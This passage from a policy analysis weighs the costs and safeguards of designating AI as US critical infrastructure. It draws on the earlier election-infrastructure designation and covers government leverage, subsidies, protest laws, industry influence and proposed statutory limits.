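AI had no designation at the time of either episode, so the government did not need one. A designation would still make it easier for a president to justify using the Defense Production Act on AI companies, because the act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. But officials can probably already justify this under the act's broad definition of national defence.

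Security clearances also give the government leverage. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, the CISA director he had fired in 2020, and ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked. A designation would probably lead more AI security staff to seek clearances. The government could then threaten to revoke access they had come to depend on.

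The companies would also share information with a government that increasingly treats AI as a matter for intelligence and law enforcement. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A new Justice Department task force handles criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to that group (Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). An AI company might reasonably ask who else would see the information it gave its lead agency.

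### Costs that elections did not have

**Public help for rich companies.** Few people minded when DHS gave free security tests to county clerks, but giving them to some of the world's most valuable companies would be harder to defend, especially while CISA is short of staff and a water utility might go without. ARI answers that companies protect their own property but lack the means to hold off a foreign government, and that the damage from a stolen model would reach far beyond its owner. This is a good argument for giving them intelligence, which they can't buy, but a weak one for free scans, which CISA could charge for or decline to provide.

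ARI also wants Congress to fund grants, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, for research on securing AI infrastructure. Smaller data centre operators could benefit too, but the public would pay to develop protections that the largest companies could afford to develop themselves.

Even without a designation, Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for large data centres. Counties and states control most land use decisions, and a designation would not override local zoning. But a developer could tell a planning board that its project was critical infrastructure, and residents might reasonably think the federal government had taken the developer's side.

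**Heavier penalties for protest**

After protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016, states began passing laws that punish trespass at critical infrastructure more severely than ordinary trespass. Oklahoma's 2017 law makes it a felony to enter such a site intending to damage it, and allows fines ten times as large for organisations that conspire with trespassers. Supporters point out that a single intruder can endanger workers and cut off a town's fuel. Civil liberties groups reply that sabotage was already a crime and that the laws frighten peaceful protesters.

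Each state writes its own list of protected sites, so a federal designation would add data centres only where a state's definition borrows the federal one. Elsewhere, legislators would still have to vote to add them, but the designation would give them an easy argument. This matters because many of the people who protest at data centres are neighbours worried about noise, water or electricity bills, and the attacks with homemade explosives are already serious crimes.

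Counties had little power over DHS, but AI companies could influence an administration because they have a lot to offer it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced an accord with the industry in September 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

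Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding noted reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the idea with the companies. Bessent sits on the Super Intelligence Force. A coordinating council would give the companies another private meeting with the officials who might regulate them.

### How much money and lawyers help

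AI companies can handle some of these problems far better than election offices could, because they can pay for their own security and go to court. Anthropic won an injunction within weeks of suing the Pentagon, and xAI got Colorado to hold off enforcing its law. County clerks who lost their federal help in 2025 had neither the money nor an obvious legal claim.

Money is less useful against informal pressure, because a lawsuit takes months and a company may need export licences, permits and federal contracts from the same government in the meantime. There are also few frontier developers, so officials can single one out, as they did with Anthropic, while its rivals compete for the lost business. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the label. States had no such reason to abandon each other, and their associations could object for all of them.

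The public cannot count on the companies to defend its interests. A developer will fight a restriction that costs it revenue, but it may go along with a request to soften its model's answer about the president.

### What Congress could write into law

A statute could have prevented some of the costs that elections suffered, but not all of them.

| Safeguard | Election cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
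| Limit the programme to theft, sabotage and outages, and ban requests about lawful speech | Switchboarding | Would have prevented most of it |
| Guarantee that state law still applies | The takeover fear of 2017 | Would have calmed some officials |
| Ban unrelated conditions on help | Pressure on states to use the SAVE database | Would have protected CISA's services, but not the separate DHS grants |
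| Name the programme and its funding in the act itself | The end of EI-ISAC funding | Would have made the cut harder and slower |
| Require officials to tell the maker about any flaw they find | The secret request to hack a voting machine | Would have made the secrecy unlawful |
| Publish an outside audit and a log of contacts each year | The long argument over what CISA had asked platforms to do | Would have shortened it |

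The first safeguard needs an explicit ban as well as a narrow purpose, because the narrow legal definition of critical infrastructure did not stop CISA from dealing with false claims. Senator Rand Paul wants a similar ban on pressing social media companies, so the idea already has some support. The ban should still allow reports of plain factual errors, such as a wrong voting date, if they go into the public log.

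Protected funding would be less reliable. An administration could still spend slowly under a binding line in a spending act, which the EI-ISAC lacked in 2026, and money doesn't help much once the staff have left.

Congress should probably have the Government Accountability Office do the audits, because it answers to Congress. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so an auditor inside the executive branch may not last. Officials could also keep sensitive contacts out of the log by phoning. Requiring companies to record officials' requests about their models' answers would catch some of those calls.

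No safeguard in the table would have saved Krebs's job. The Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress generally can't protect the head of a single-director agency from dismissal, so a president could still remove CISA's director for vouching for a model's security, or for refusing to.

These protections depend on Congress, but under the main proposal the president would designate AI by memorandum. A president could include a narrow purpose and a promise about state law in the memorandum, but the next president could delete both, as Padilla feared would happen to Johnson's promises about elections.
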